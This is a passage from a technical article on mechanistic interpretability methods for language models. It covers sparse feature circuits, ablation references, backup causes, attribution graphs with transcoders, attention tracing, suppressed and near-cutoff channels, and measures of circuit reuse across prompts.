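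Better evidence comes from SHIFT, an application in "Sparse Feature Circuits". The researchers trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They found a circuit for each classifier, inspected its channels, and judged that 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma had nothing to do with profession. They set those channels to zero and tested the classifiers on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses.

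| Model | Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia-70M | Channels ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia-70M | Ablated and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Channels ablated | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ablated and retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

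Retraining used only the original, biased biographies, and ablating the same number of random channels changed almost nothing. So the channels' labels remained accurate for combinations of gender and profession that were missing from the prompts used to find the circuit. A simpler baseline can also get this result without SAEs. It compares each biography with 20 keywords about the two professions, and it matched profession 83.3% of the time with Pythia and 90.2% with Gemma.

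### What a contrast pair can reveal

Suppose the example with "The teachers" also has a channel B, which is active where a present-tense verb is due. Later layers depend on B to turn a plural subject into a preference for "are". A present-tense verb is due in both prompts, so B's activation is 2.0 on both. Its gradient is 0.9, more than twice A's, but its score is 0.9 × (2.0 − 2.0) = 0. Setting B to zero would change m by about 0.9 × (0 − 2.0) = −1.8, a larger effect than A's. Integrated gradients also give B a score of zero, because they multiply by the same difference in activation.

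The faithfulness test doesn't detect the omission either. It sets every node outside the circuit to its average over the prompts, and B's average is 2.0, so B has the same influence as before. A circuit can therefore score 1 without including a channel that the behaviour depends on.

So the contrast pair determines which parts of a mechanism can appear in the circuit. Pairs that differ in grammatical number can reveal only the parts whose activations vary with number. Finding B would require a pair in which only one prompt calls for a verb. The activations of the boundary detectors in the circuits of Marks and colleagues must differ at least slightly between singular and plural subjects, or the detectors would have scored zero. "Boundary detector" is therefore probably not a full description of them.

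The choice of metric matters for similar reasons. When Marks and colleagues looked for the circuit that continues a numbered list, they found a channel that promotes the next item but no earlier channels feeding into it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, reran the method with that channel's activation as the metric and found a chain of earlier channels that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

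Mueller's explanation is that one event can cause a second, and the second can cause a third, without the third depending on the first. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, a channel can strongly affect a second channel that affects the output, and still have little effect on the output itself.

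### Zero, mean and resample ablation

B's score depends on the replacement value. Instead of using a channel's value on a corrupted prompt, researchers can set the channel to zero (zero ablation), to an average (mean ablation), or to its value on some other text (resample ablation). The table shows the estimated change in m for both channels, based on their gradients on the clean prompt. The estimates assume that the prompt set contains equal numbers of the clean and corrupted prompts, and that each channel fires on 1% of tokens in general text, with an average activation of 2.0 when it does.

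| Replacement | A's new value | Change in m | B's new value | Change in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value on the corrupted prompt | 0.5 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mean over the prompt set | 1.75 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Mean over general text | 0.02 | −1.19 | 0.02 | −1.78 |
| Value at a random token of general text | Usually 0 | −1.2 | Usually 0 | −1.8 |
| Zero | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.8 |

A matters more in the first two rows and B in the last three. So for sparse channels, the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation may matter less than whether the reference comes from general text or from prompts similar to the one being studied. A researcher who wants to know why the model prefers "are" in this prompt and "is" in another should use the first kind of reference in the table. To find everything the preference depends on, they need a reference closer to the last kind.

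Zero is a natural reference value for an SAE channel because the channel is zero most of the time. Mueller notes that zero ablation is harder to justify for other units, whose normal value may be far from zero. Replacing activations with their mean has a similar problem. In an example Mueller takes from Neel Nanda, the joint activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, which no input produces.

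The choice between zero ablation and resampling can overturn a result about neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in several language models and reported that the two methods "disagree completely about the same neurons".

### Backup causes

Any test that changes one channel at a time has a more basic problem. Mueller argues that single ablations will miss causes whenever an effect has more than one sufficient cause. Mueller uses a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it would still have broken if one of them hadn't thrown.

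If an output is the sum of two channels' activations, capped at 1, and both activations are 1, then ablating either channel leaves the output at 1, while ablating both lowers it to 0. The gradient for each channel is zero because the sum is above the cap. Integrated gradients for one channel are also zero, which is correct because ablating that channel alone has no effect. Lowering both channels together along the path would give each a score of −0.5. But this method works only for channels that don't feed into each other, so it would miss a backup further down the network.

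Mueller separates this case, called overdetermination, from preemption, in which the second cause acts only if the first one fails. Researchers have found preemption in language models. Wang and colleagues described attention heads that take over when others are ablated, and McGrath and colleagues found that later layers can compensate for ablated earlier ones. According to Mueller, ablating one component at a time would reveal the first cause but miss the backup. That seems to assume that the backup compensates only partly, because if it compensated fully, ablating the first cause would not change the output.

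Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Causes in a neural network usually add up, so each makes some measurable difference. But circuit methods discard nodes whose effects fall below a threshold, so they could miss most of the causes of a behaviour that depends a little on each of many channels.

Mueller's main practical suggestion is to switch channels on as well as off. In the capped example, on a prompt where both channels are at 0, setting either one to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1, which shows that both are causes. Switching channels on isn't enough by itself, because some outputs need two channels at once. Turning on only one of them does nothing, but when both are on, turning either one off removes the effect.

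Researchers could also ablate channels in combination, but the number of combinations grows too fast to test them all. A single Gemma-2-2B dictionary of 16,384 channels contains about 134 million pairs. Removing a whole circuit and looking for a backup takes less computation. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies circuits that represent whether something is animate, took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, removed its connections, and repeated the search on what was left. The second search found no strong, compact backup. According to the paper, a backup might still exist if it is spread over many more connections, or if finding it takes different prompts or a different objective.

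Redundancy can also affect which circuit a researcher reports. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that when several pathways do the same job, a pruning method keeps some and discards others, and small differences between prompt sets can change which ones it keeps. Two researchers may then report different circuits for the same computation.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied Geneformer, a biological model, and found that ablating related features together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The ratio of the joint effect to that sum was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples. The paper attributes this to redundant copies, but a backup of Mueller's kind would push the ratio above 1, since in the capped example the separate effects are both 0 and the joint effect is 1. A ratio below 1 fits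 better with features that the same later step depends on, because removing the first would then cause most of the joint effect.

### Tests on single-token channels

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran ablations on a much larger scale. They used single-token channels, which fire on one word and its close variants, so their labels are hard to dispute. If a label correctly describes what the channel does in the model as well as when it fires, ablating the channel should lower the model's logit for that word (the word's score before conversion to a probability).

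For each layer, researchers chose single-token channels, whose decoder direction lies close to one word's embedding (the vector that represents the word at the model's input) and much less close to any other. They zeroed each channel wherever it fired in 4,096 passages of web text, and did the same with randomly chosen channels of similar activation strength. Zeroing the single-token channels lowered the logit significantly more than zeroing the random ones in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE.

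Many of the channels have small effects, so "causally necessary" is a strong term for them. Removing channels for numbers lowered the token's logit by 0.52 on average, which cuts the token's odds by about 40% if the other logits stay the same. Removing channels for content nouns, which make up just over half of the total, lowered the logit by 0.063 on average, or about 6% in odds, and only 13% of these channels shifted it by more than 0.1.

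Some of the effect probably comes from how Cho and colleagues chose the channels. A direction close to a word's embedding often raises that word's logit directly, so subtracting it should lower the logit even if no later layer uses it. Consistent with this, the damage grows with depth. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope SAEs, it rises from 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last quarter. Cho and colleagues also compared their channels with others whose directions were just as close to an embedding. The single-token channels still did more damage in eight of nine settings, so the selection doesn't explain the whole effect.

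When a channel fires on a word, that word's logit at the same position is the model's score for the word appearing again immediately after. Models rarely repeat words this way, so lowering that score may have little to do with how the model normally uses the channel.

The study's comparison of SAEs is probably more useful. On Gemma-3-1B, single-token channels from GemmaScope SAEs had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers, while those from BatchTopK SAEs had one in 18 of 25. A researcher who ablated a channel from one SAE and found no effect might therefore have found one with the other SAE.

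Cho and colleagues also converted the activation at the ablated layer directly into output scores and checked whether the word stayed within twice its original rank. It did for 62–71% of channels in the two Gemma-2 models with GemmaScope SAEs, and for 96–98% with another SAE family, LlamaScope. They describe the LlamaScope channels as locally redundant. The rest of the activation already contained enough information about the word, and later layers can't have compensated for the ablation because none had run at the point of measurement. The LlamaScope results come from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, so the difference could be due to the model, the SAE or both, although the abstract presents it as a contrast on the same base model.

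### Circuits made of plain neurons

An important argument for using SAE channels was that they gave small circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can give circuits just as small, and that the earlier comparison had put neurons at a disadvantage.

Earlier work used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neuron baseline. Each neuron in the layer applies a nonlinear step, and a matrix then spreads the resulting activation over all the output coordinates, so a mechanism that uses a single neuron can look as though it involves thousands of coordinates. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before that matrix. On the same agreement task, this time in Llama-3.1-8B, their circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

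A better scoring method closed the remaining gap. Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models, so Arora and colleagues replaced them with RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear when it computes the gradient. For example, many MLP neurons multiply their input by a gate that depends on the input, and RelP holds that gate fixed at its current value. RelP needs one backward pass, while their integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on held-out sentences. They measured both on the original model, so the linear approximation affected only the choice of neurons.

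Neuron circuits don't need an error node, so they avoid one of the main weaknesses of sparse feature circuits. If neurons can do as well, the small size of an SAE circuit is not evidence that its channels are the units the model computes with.

Whether people can understand the neurons is a separate question. Marks and colleagues had people rate how interpretable units were, from 0 to 100. Channels with large effects averaged 62 on the agreement task and 82 on the biography task. Neurons averaged 30 and 36, but many of those "neurons" were again output coordinates. Arora and colleagues found some neurons with a clear role. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, rescaling one neuron changed its top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 examples. But they say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret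 easily.

Their main comparison uses contrast pairs, so a neuron that behaves like channel B would be missing from these circuits too. They repeated the comparison without pairs by scoring each neuron against zero, which would give B a score of about −1.8. Circuits made of neurons were still smaller than those made of the alternatives. But they still tested faithfulness with mean ablation, so if B's activation is the same on every prompt, leaving it out of the circuit doesn't reduce faithfulness.

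## Evidence from tracing a single prompt

A sparse feature circuit averages over many contrast pairs, so it describes what those prompts have in common. To find out why a model gave its answer to one prompt, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active channel contributed to the other channels and to the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended a method by Dunefsky and colleagues to draw such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

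### Replacing the MLP layers

An MLP layer usually sits between SAEs at two points in a model, and its nonlinear steps make it hard to determine how much a channel in the first SAE contributed to a channel in the second. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use transcoders, which predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The transcoder's channels replace the layer's neurons, so no MLP is left between one channel and the next.

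Each channel in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with separate transcoders for each layer had a seven-step path of channels that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced them all with channels in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misdescribes how the original model works if that model builds up the Copenhagen signal layer by layer.

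When the researchers replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts, which excluded any that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. So for each prompt they study, they add the reconstruction errors back in. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activations. The result, which they call the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The added errors guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

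### Nodes, edges and pruning

The graph has a node for each active channel at each token, each input token, each reconstruction error and each likely output token. An inactive channel gets no node. The edge from a source channel s to a target channel t has the value

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

w(s → t) = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s,ℓ is the direction it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder direction. The matrix J_ℓ maps what the source writes at layer ℓ to the target's input, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. Because every step between source and target is linear, the target's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming edges.

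*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by much the same team, applies the method to prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph includes channels for Texas and for saying a capital, and both feed channels that promote "Austin". As an example with invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" channel has activation 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" channel is 0.5. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2.0. If a "say a capital" channel contributes 1.2 and an error node 0.3, the "say Austin" channel has a pre-activation of 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 3.5. If the "Texas" signal arrives through an attention head, its weight depends on how strongly that head attended to the earlier token. With half as much attention, the edge would be 1.0.

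Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. In the example, "Texas" supplies 57% of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the answer, "Texas" has an influence of 0.5 × 0.57, or about 0.29, along this path, and its other paths add to that. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. On one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, compared with 236 when they kept 95% of the influence.

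They then group similar channels by hand into "supernodes", such as all the channels for Texas. None of the automated methods they tried covered every kind of group they needed.

### Testing a graph with interventions

The graph describes the local replacement model, so researchers still need to check it against the original model. Ameisen and colleagues do this by changing a channel's activation and adjusting what it writes over a chosen range of layers. They then hold the MLP outputs in that range at the adjusted values and run the original model from there.

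This test is easy for direct edges to pass. With attention frozen, the experiment largely repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge, so Ameisen and colleagues say that confirmation is "nearly forced". The test is more informative for indirect effects. If the graph shows channel A exciting B and B exciting C, researchers can check whether suppressing A lowers C and changes the answer.

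The Dallas graph passes a fairly demanding test of this kind. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" channels and activated "California" channels that they had found on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain that answer. But the graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" channels to "Austin", so the two-step route isn't the only one.

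The addition prompt "calc: 36+59=" gave a messier result. The graph has one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the channels for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the channels for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The pathways seem to be separate, as they are in the graph, but the graph doesn't predict exactly how the model will answer when one is suppressed.

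Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one channel's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. But when they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the resulting activation changes had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 one layer later, and lower after further layers. For the case studies, they typically changed several channels at once, often to a negative multiple of their original activations, and reported the layer range with the largest effect. Those experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

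### How local the graphs are, and how often they help

Ameisen and colleagues would ultimately like to find circuits that hold on all inputs. They write that their own work "falls short by only offering a locally valid attribution graph". The active channels, their activations, the attention patterns and the reconstruction errors all come from one prompt and can all change on the next. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no channel that was active on all twelve. (The dot products between channels' directions, which come from the weights, stay the same.)

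Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is their own judgement about prompts they chose, so it may not hold for other models or kinds of prompt. Their published cases come from the successes, and they say that even for these they describe only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Reconstruction errors account for some of the failures. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request written in scrambled letters for malware, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. An error node has no incoming edges, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal channels.

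A graph can also lack the channels that the researchers were looking for. Lindsey and colleagues studied rhyming poems, and in about half of the poems they found channels for a planned rhyme word that were active before the line began. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no channel for the word the model planned.

### What frozen attention leaves out

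Freezing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, but the graph then can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that information travelled from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the model picked out that word, which is the interesting part. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* don't show this either, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed.

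The graphs are similarly unhelpful for multiple-choice questions. When asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, the model answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question, so it leaves out the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this missing step. An attention head calculates a score for each pair of tokens, consisting of the token that receives information (the query) and the one that might supply it (the key). In a standard head,

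score = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k

where x_q and x_k are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens and W_QK is a matrix belonging to the head. Writing each vector as a sum of SAE channels splits the score into one term for each pair of channels:

a_i a_j (d_iᵀ W_QK d_j)

where channel i is active at the query and channel j at the key. Biases and reconstruction errors supply further terms. Kamath and colleagues rank these terms by size, and they also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge in the graph, so that they know which heads to examine.

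In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads responded to channels for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed these channels at the first "Sally", only as keys and only for those heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other names for aunts. This required intervening on about 3–10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that some heads normally compensate when others stop attending. In the multiple-choice case, the heads responded to "correct answer" channels on 1945, but errors hid much of what had activated those channels.

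A frozen graph can omit the reason for a model's answer. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether bananas are yellow and "No" when asked whether they are red. In both graphs, the channels that decide the answer receive input from broadly similar channels on the word "banana", so neither graph gives an obvious reason for the difference. The difference lies in the heads that carry this input. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Swapping a "yellow" channel for a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

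With this extension, the number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder channels grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues went back to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge spans only one layer. But this puts the model's own MLPs between the channels again. Edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for very small changes or only on the prompt being traced.

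The method also explains a head's scores better than it explains the final attention pattern, because a token's share of the attention also depends on the other tokens' scores. If there are only two tokens, one with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention when the other scores 0, but half when the other also scores 3. Kamath and colleagues can look up the terms that lowered another token's score, but they have no automatic way of finding the important ones.

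### Suppressed channels

Attribution graphs show only active channels, which can hide part of the explanation, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section. For example, a model sometimes gives an answer because one channel has kept another from firing, and the graph omits the inactive channel.

One example comes from Lindsey and colleagues' work on hallucination. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises that it can't find a record of him. The graph for this response contains a group of "can't answer" channels. Channels that fire in almost any user-assistant conversation activate them, and channels for unfamiliar names activate them further. So not answering seems to be the model's default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, channels for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" channels, and the model answers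 "Basketball".

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" channel needs a pre-activation above 1 to fire.

| Input to the "can't answer" channel | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Channels active in any assistant conversation | +3 | +3 |
| Unfamiliar-name channels | +2 | 0 |
| Known-answer channels | 0 | −5 |
| Pre-activation | 5 | −2 |
| Activation | 5 | 0 |

With Jordan, the "can't answer" channel has an activation of zero, so it has no node and the graph doesn't show the −5 that turned it off. Even if the channel had a node, its edge to the apology would be zero, because an edge is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. The graph shows only a path from Jordan to basketball. That path is real, but it doesn't explain why the model answered at all, since without the −5 the "can't answer" channel would have had an activation of 3.

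Ablating the "can't answer" channel on the Jordan prompt wouldn't reveal its role either, because its activation is already zero. In the real model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the "can't answer" channels were either inactive or more weakly active with Jordan than with Batkin, so some could still have nodes in the Jordan graph. But a weakly active channel has small edges, which pruning may remove. The graph also doesn't show that the channel was more active on another prompt.

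The interventions mostly support this account. Activating the known-answer channels on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name channels on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to cause a refusal, and the interventions generally had to be much stronger than the natural activations. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

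The same suppression can explain a mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Some known-answer channels were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these channels strongly enough, the "can't answer" channels became more active and the model refused. A graph of only the active channels would show where the model got a plausible title, but not why it didn't refuse.

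Researchers can add a silent channel to a graph if they already suspect that it matters, but a transcoder has millions of silent channels. Lindsey and colleagues knew which ones to add because they had compared the Batkin and Jordan prompts and found that the "can't answer" channels differed. This method requires the researcher to think of the right comparison. Ameisen and colleagues suggest instead ablating active channels to see which silent ones start firing. In the example, ablating the known-answer channels would reveal the "can't answer" channel.

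### Gates that are only partly closed

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma3-27B. The experimenters steered the model with a vector for a concept such as "bread" and asked whether it detected an injected thought. With their main prompt, the model said yes in somewhat under 40% of trials with steering and in none of the trials without it.

Using transcoders, they found 200 candidate "gate" channels that push the answer towards "No". Many of these are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. Upstream channels, which they call evidence carriers, become more active and suppress the gates. For the top-ranked gate, ablating all the carriers during an injection roughly doubled its activation, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts.

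Unlike the inactive "can't answer" channels, this gate still has a large activation when the carriers suppress it, so an attribution graph could include it. But its edge would count against the answer "Yes". The model answers "Yes" because the injection weakens the gate's push towards "No", and a graph of one run can't show this without a comparison to a run without the injection.

The ablation results support this explanation. Here, ablating a channel means resetting it to its value without an injection, which for most gates means turning it *up*. Ablating the gates cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, while ablating the 200 channels that pushed most strongly towards "Yes" had no meaningful effect. So someone who looked only for channels with positive edges to the answer would have picked 200 that had little effect on detection.

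The account of the carriers has weaker support. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and ablating the top-ranked ones lowered the detection rate only modestly. The top-ranked gate's activation also correlates only weakly with detection (−0.23), so by itself it accounts for about 5% of the variation. The paper addresses the comparison problem in its own graphs by calculating how each channel contributes to the effect of increasing the injection strength.

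### Channels just below the cutoff

A silent channel can also start firing when a researcher intervenes on another. In the Jordan example, ablating the known-answer channels would raise the "can't answer" channel from 0 to 3, but a graph without a node for that channel can't predict this. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often such changes happen in TopK SAEs, where only the k channels with the largest pre-activations fire.

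Li used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring points in a small Pythia model. At 512 positions in ordinary text, Li zeroed each active channel in the first SAE, one at a time, and recorded which channels were active in the second. The second SAE's set of active channels changed in 74–89% of cases. Reducing a channel's activation by 10% changed the set in 19–25% of cases.

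These changes are frequent because many channels are close to the cutoff. They are also large because a channel that enters the active set jumps from zero to about the value of the cutoff, and one that leaves drops to zero. In ablations that changed the set, the channels that entered or left accounted on average for 73–84% of the squared size of the total change in activations.

An ordinary attribution graph predicts how each pre-activation will change but keeps the original set of active channels. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the pre-activations, including those of silent channels, and picks the top k again. A channel's margin is how far its pre-activation would have to move, with the others unchanged, for the channel to enter or leave the active set. If the part of the model between the two SAEs responds linearly to the intervention, the margin graph's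 prediction is exact.

The table gives each method's median error for zero ablations. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

| Model and layers | Selection rule | Ordinary graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 and 4 | TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, 1 and 2 | TopK | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, 4 and 5 | TopK | 0.784 | 0.106 |
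| Pythia-160M, 6 and 7 | TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 and 4 | TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 and 4 | ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 |

Most of the improvement comes from picking the top k again rather than from tracking the silent channels. Li tried a version that tracked every channel but compared each one with the old cutoff. That version's error was 0.516, against 0.033 for the margin graph, averaged over ablations and milder interventions on the first pair in the table.

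The margin graph's advantage over the ordinary graph shrinks when researchers ablate many channels together, because the model's response becomes less linear. With all 16 active channels ablated on the first pair, the margin graph did slightly worse, with an error of 0.670 against 0.631. The margin graph can also be slower than running that part of the model again, and took 3.5 times as long on a graphics processor for 48 interventions at one position.

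The last two rows of the table compare selection rules on the same model and layers. Under ReLU, a channel that has only just started firing has an activation close to zero. Ablations pushed at least one channel across zero in 69% of cases, but those channels accounted for only 5% of the squared change. The two SAEs also differ in their training, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in the ordinary graph's error. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, under which an activation jumps from zero to a threshold when the channel starts firing. Their graphs could therefore have a similar problem, but Li tested no JumpReLU SAEs, so the size of any such problem is unknown.

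### Better channel predictions, worse output predictions

Li then wrote each graph's predicted activations back into Pythia-70M at layer 4 and compared the model's output with its output after the real ablation. The task was subject–verb agreement, and Li measured the output as the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Over 4,893 ablations, the ordinary graph's predictions were off by 0.146 on average. The margin graph's were off by 0.285, which is worse than the 0.237 error from predicting no change.

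The reason is that Li kept the reconstruction error at its value from before the ablation. The three-channel dictionary from earlier shows how this goes wrong. Under TopK with k = 1, the activation (2.4, 0.7) made channel A fire at 2.0 and left 1.5 along B's direction in the error. Suppose an upstream ablation lowers A's pre-activation to 1.4 and raises B's to 1.6. B then replaces A as the active channel, and the error becomes 1.4 along A's direction.

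| | Active channel | Error | Total along A | Total along B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ablation | A = 2.0 | 1.5 along B | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| After the ablation | B = 1.6 | 1.4 along A | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary graph, old error | A = 1.4 | 1.5 along B | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Margin graph, old error | B = 1.6 | 1.5 along B | 0 | 3.1 |

The margin graph predicts both channels correctly, but the old error already contains B's contribution, so writing the prediction back counts B twice and omits A. The ordinary graph gets both channels wrong but almost reproduces the model's activation.

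The same thing happens in the real SAEs. On the public TopK pairs, the entering and leaving channels together typically represent a change 1.25–1.72 times as large as the change in the model's activation, and a change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess. On the ReLU pair, the ratio is only 0.045. So when one TopK channel switches off and another switches on, the model's activation may have changed very little, and the switch alone doesn't show a large change in the computation.

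Li tested the output on only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the problem could affect other methods that hold the reconstruction error fixed, including Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model. The problem also affects predictions made in stages. When Li predicted the activations in a middle SAE, decoded them and used the result to predict those in a third SAE, the error was 0.884 with the ordinary graph and 0.999 with the margin graph. Passing the change through the model's residual stream without decoding it in the middle reduced the error to 0.053.

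The cutoff also makes graphs from different dictionaries look less alike than they are. Li trained several pairs of SAEs on the same layers of Pythia-70M from different random starting points and tried to rebuild one pair's graph by combining channels from another. Using all of the second pair's channels recovered 85% of the graph between the first pair's active channels, measured by squared size. Using only the second pair's active channels recovered 47%. Adding back the tenth of the silent channels closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. A contribution that one dictionary assigns to an active channel may therefore belong, in another dictionary, to a channel that falls just short of firing and has no node in the graph.

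## Evidence from repeating the analysis on other prompts

Researchers can test whether the same channels matter on different prompts for the same task by repeating the analysis on each prompt and counting how many channels recur. An attribution graph for one prompt can't show this, and neither can a sparse feature circuit averaged over many prompts. If most of the channels recur, the circuit more plausibly describes how the model performs the task in general. If few do, the model may be using different mechanisms on different prompts, but there are other possible explanations.

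### How to measure reuse

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, score every node in the model on each of 1,000 prompts for a task. The K% of nodes with the highest scores on prompt i form that prompt's circuit, C_i. The nodes that appear in at least a share P of these circuits form the task circuit, S_P. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit:

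Reuse@P = average over prompts of |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

where the vertical bars count nodes. Suppose that three prompts give circuits of four channels each. With P = 50%, a channel has to appear in at least two of the three circuits, so the task circuit consists of channels 1, 2 and 3. With P = 100%, it is only channel 1.

| Prompt | Channels in its circuit | Share in the task circuit, P = 50% | Share in the task circuit, P = 100% |
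|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Second | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Third | 1, 3, 7, 8 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Average (reuse) | | 58% | 25% |

Reuse can be low even when the circuits are organised. Suppose a task's prompts fall into three equal families, and every prompt in a family uses exactly the same channels, which no other family uses. Each channel then appears in a third of the circuits, so the task circuit at P = 50% is empty and reuse is zero.

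### Reuse in Gemma-2-2B

Li and Subramani tested individual neurons and whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) in five models, and SAE channels in one of them, Gemma-2-2B. They used a GemmaScope SAE with 16,384 channels after each of the model's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 channels. Their main scoring rule applies integrated gradients to contrast pairs, so only channels whose activation differs within the pair get a nonzero score. About 10,700 to 31,100 channels got a nonzero score on each prompt. The top 10% of these, roughly 1,000 to 3,000 channels, formed the prompt's circuit.

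The table shows reuse at P = 50% and how setting the task circuit's channels to zero affected the model's accuracy on 200 held-out prompts.

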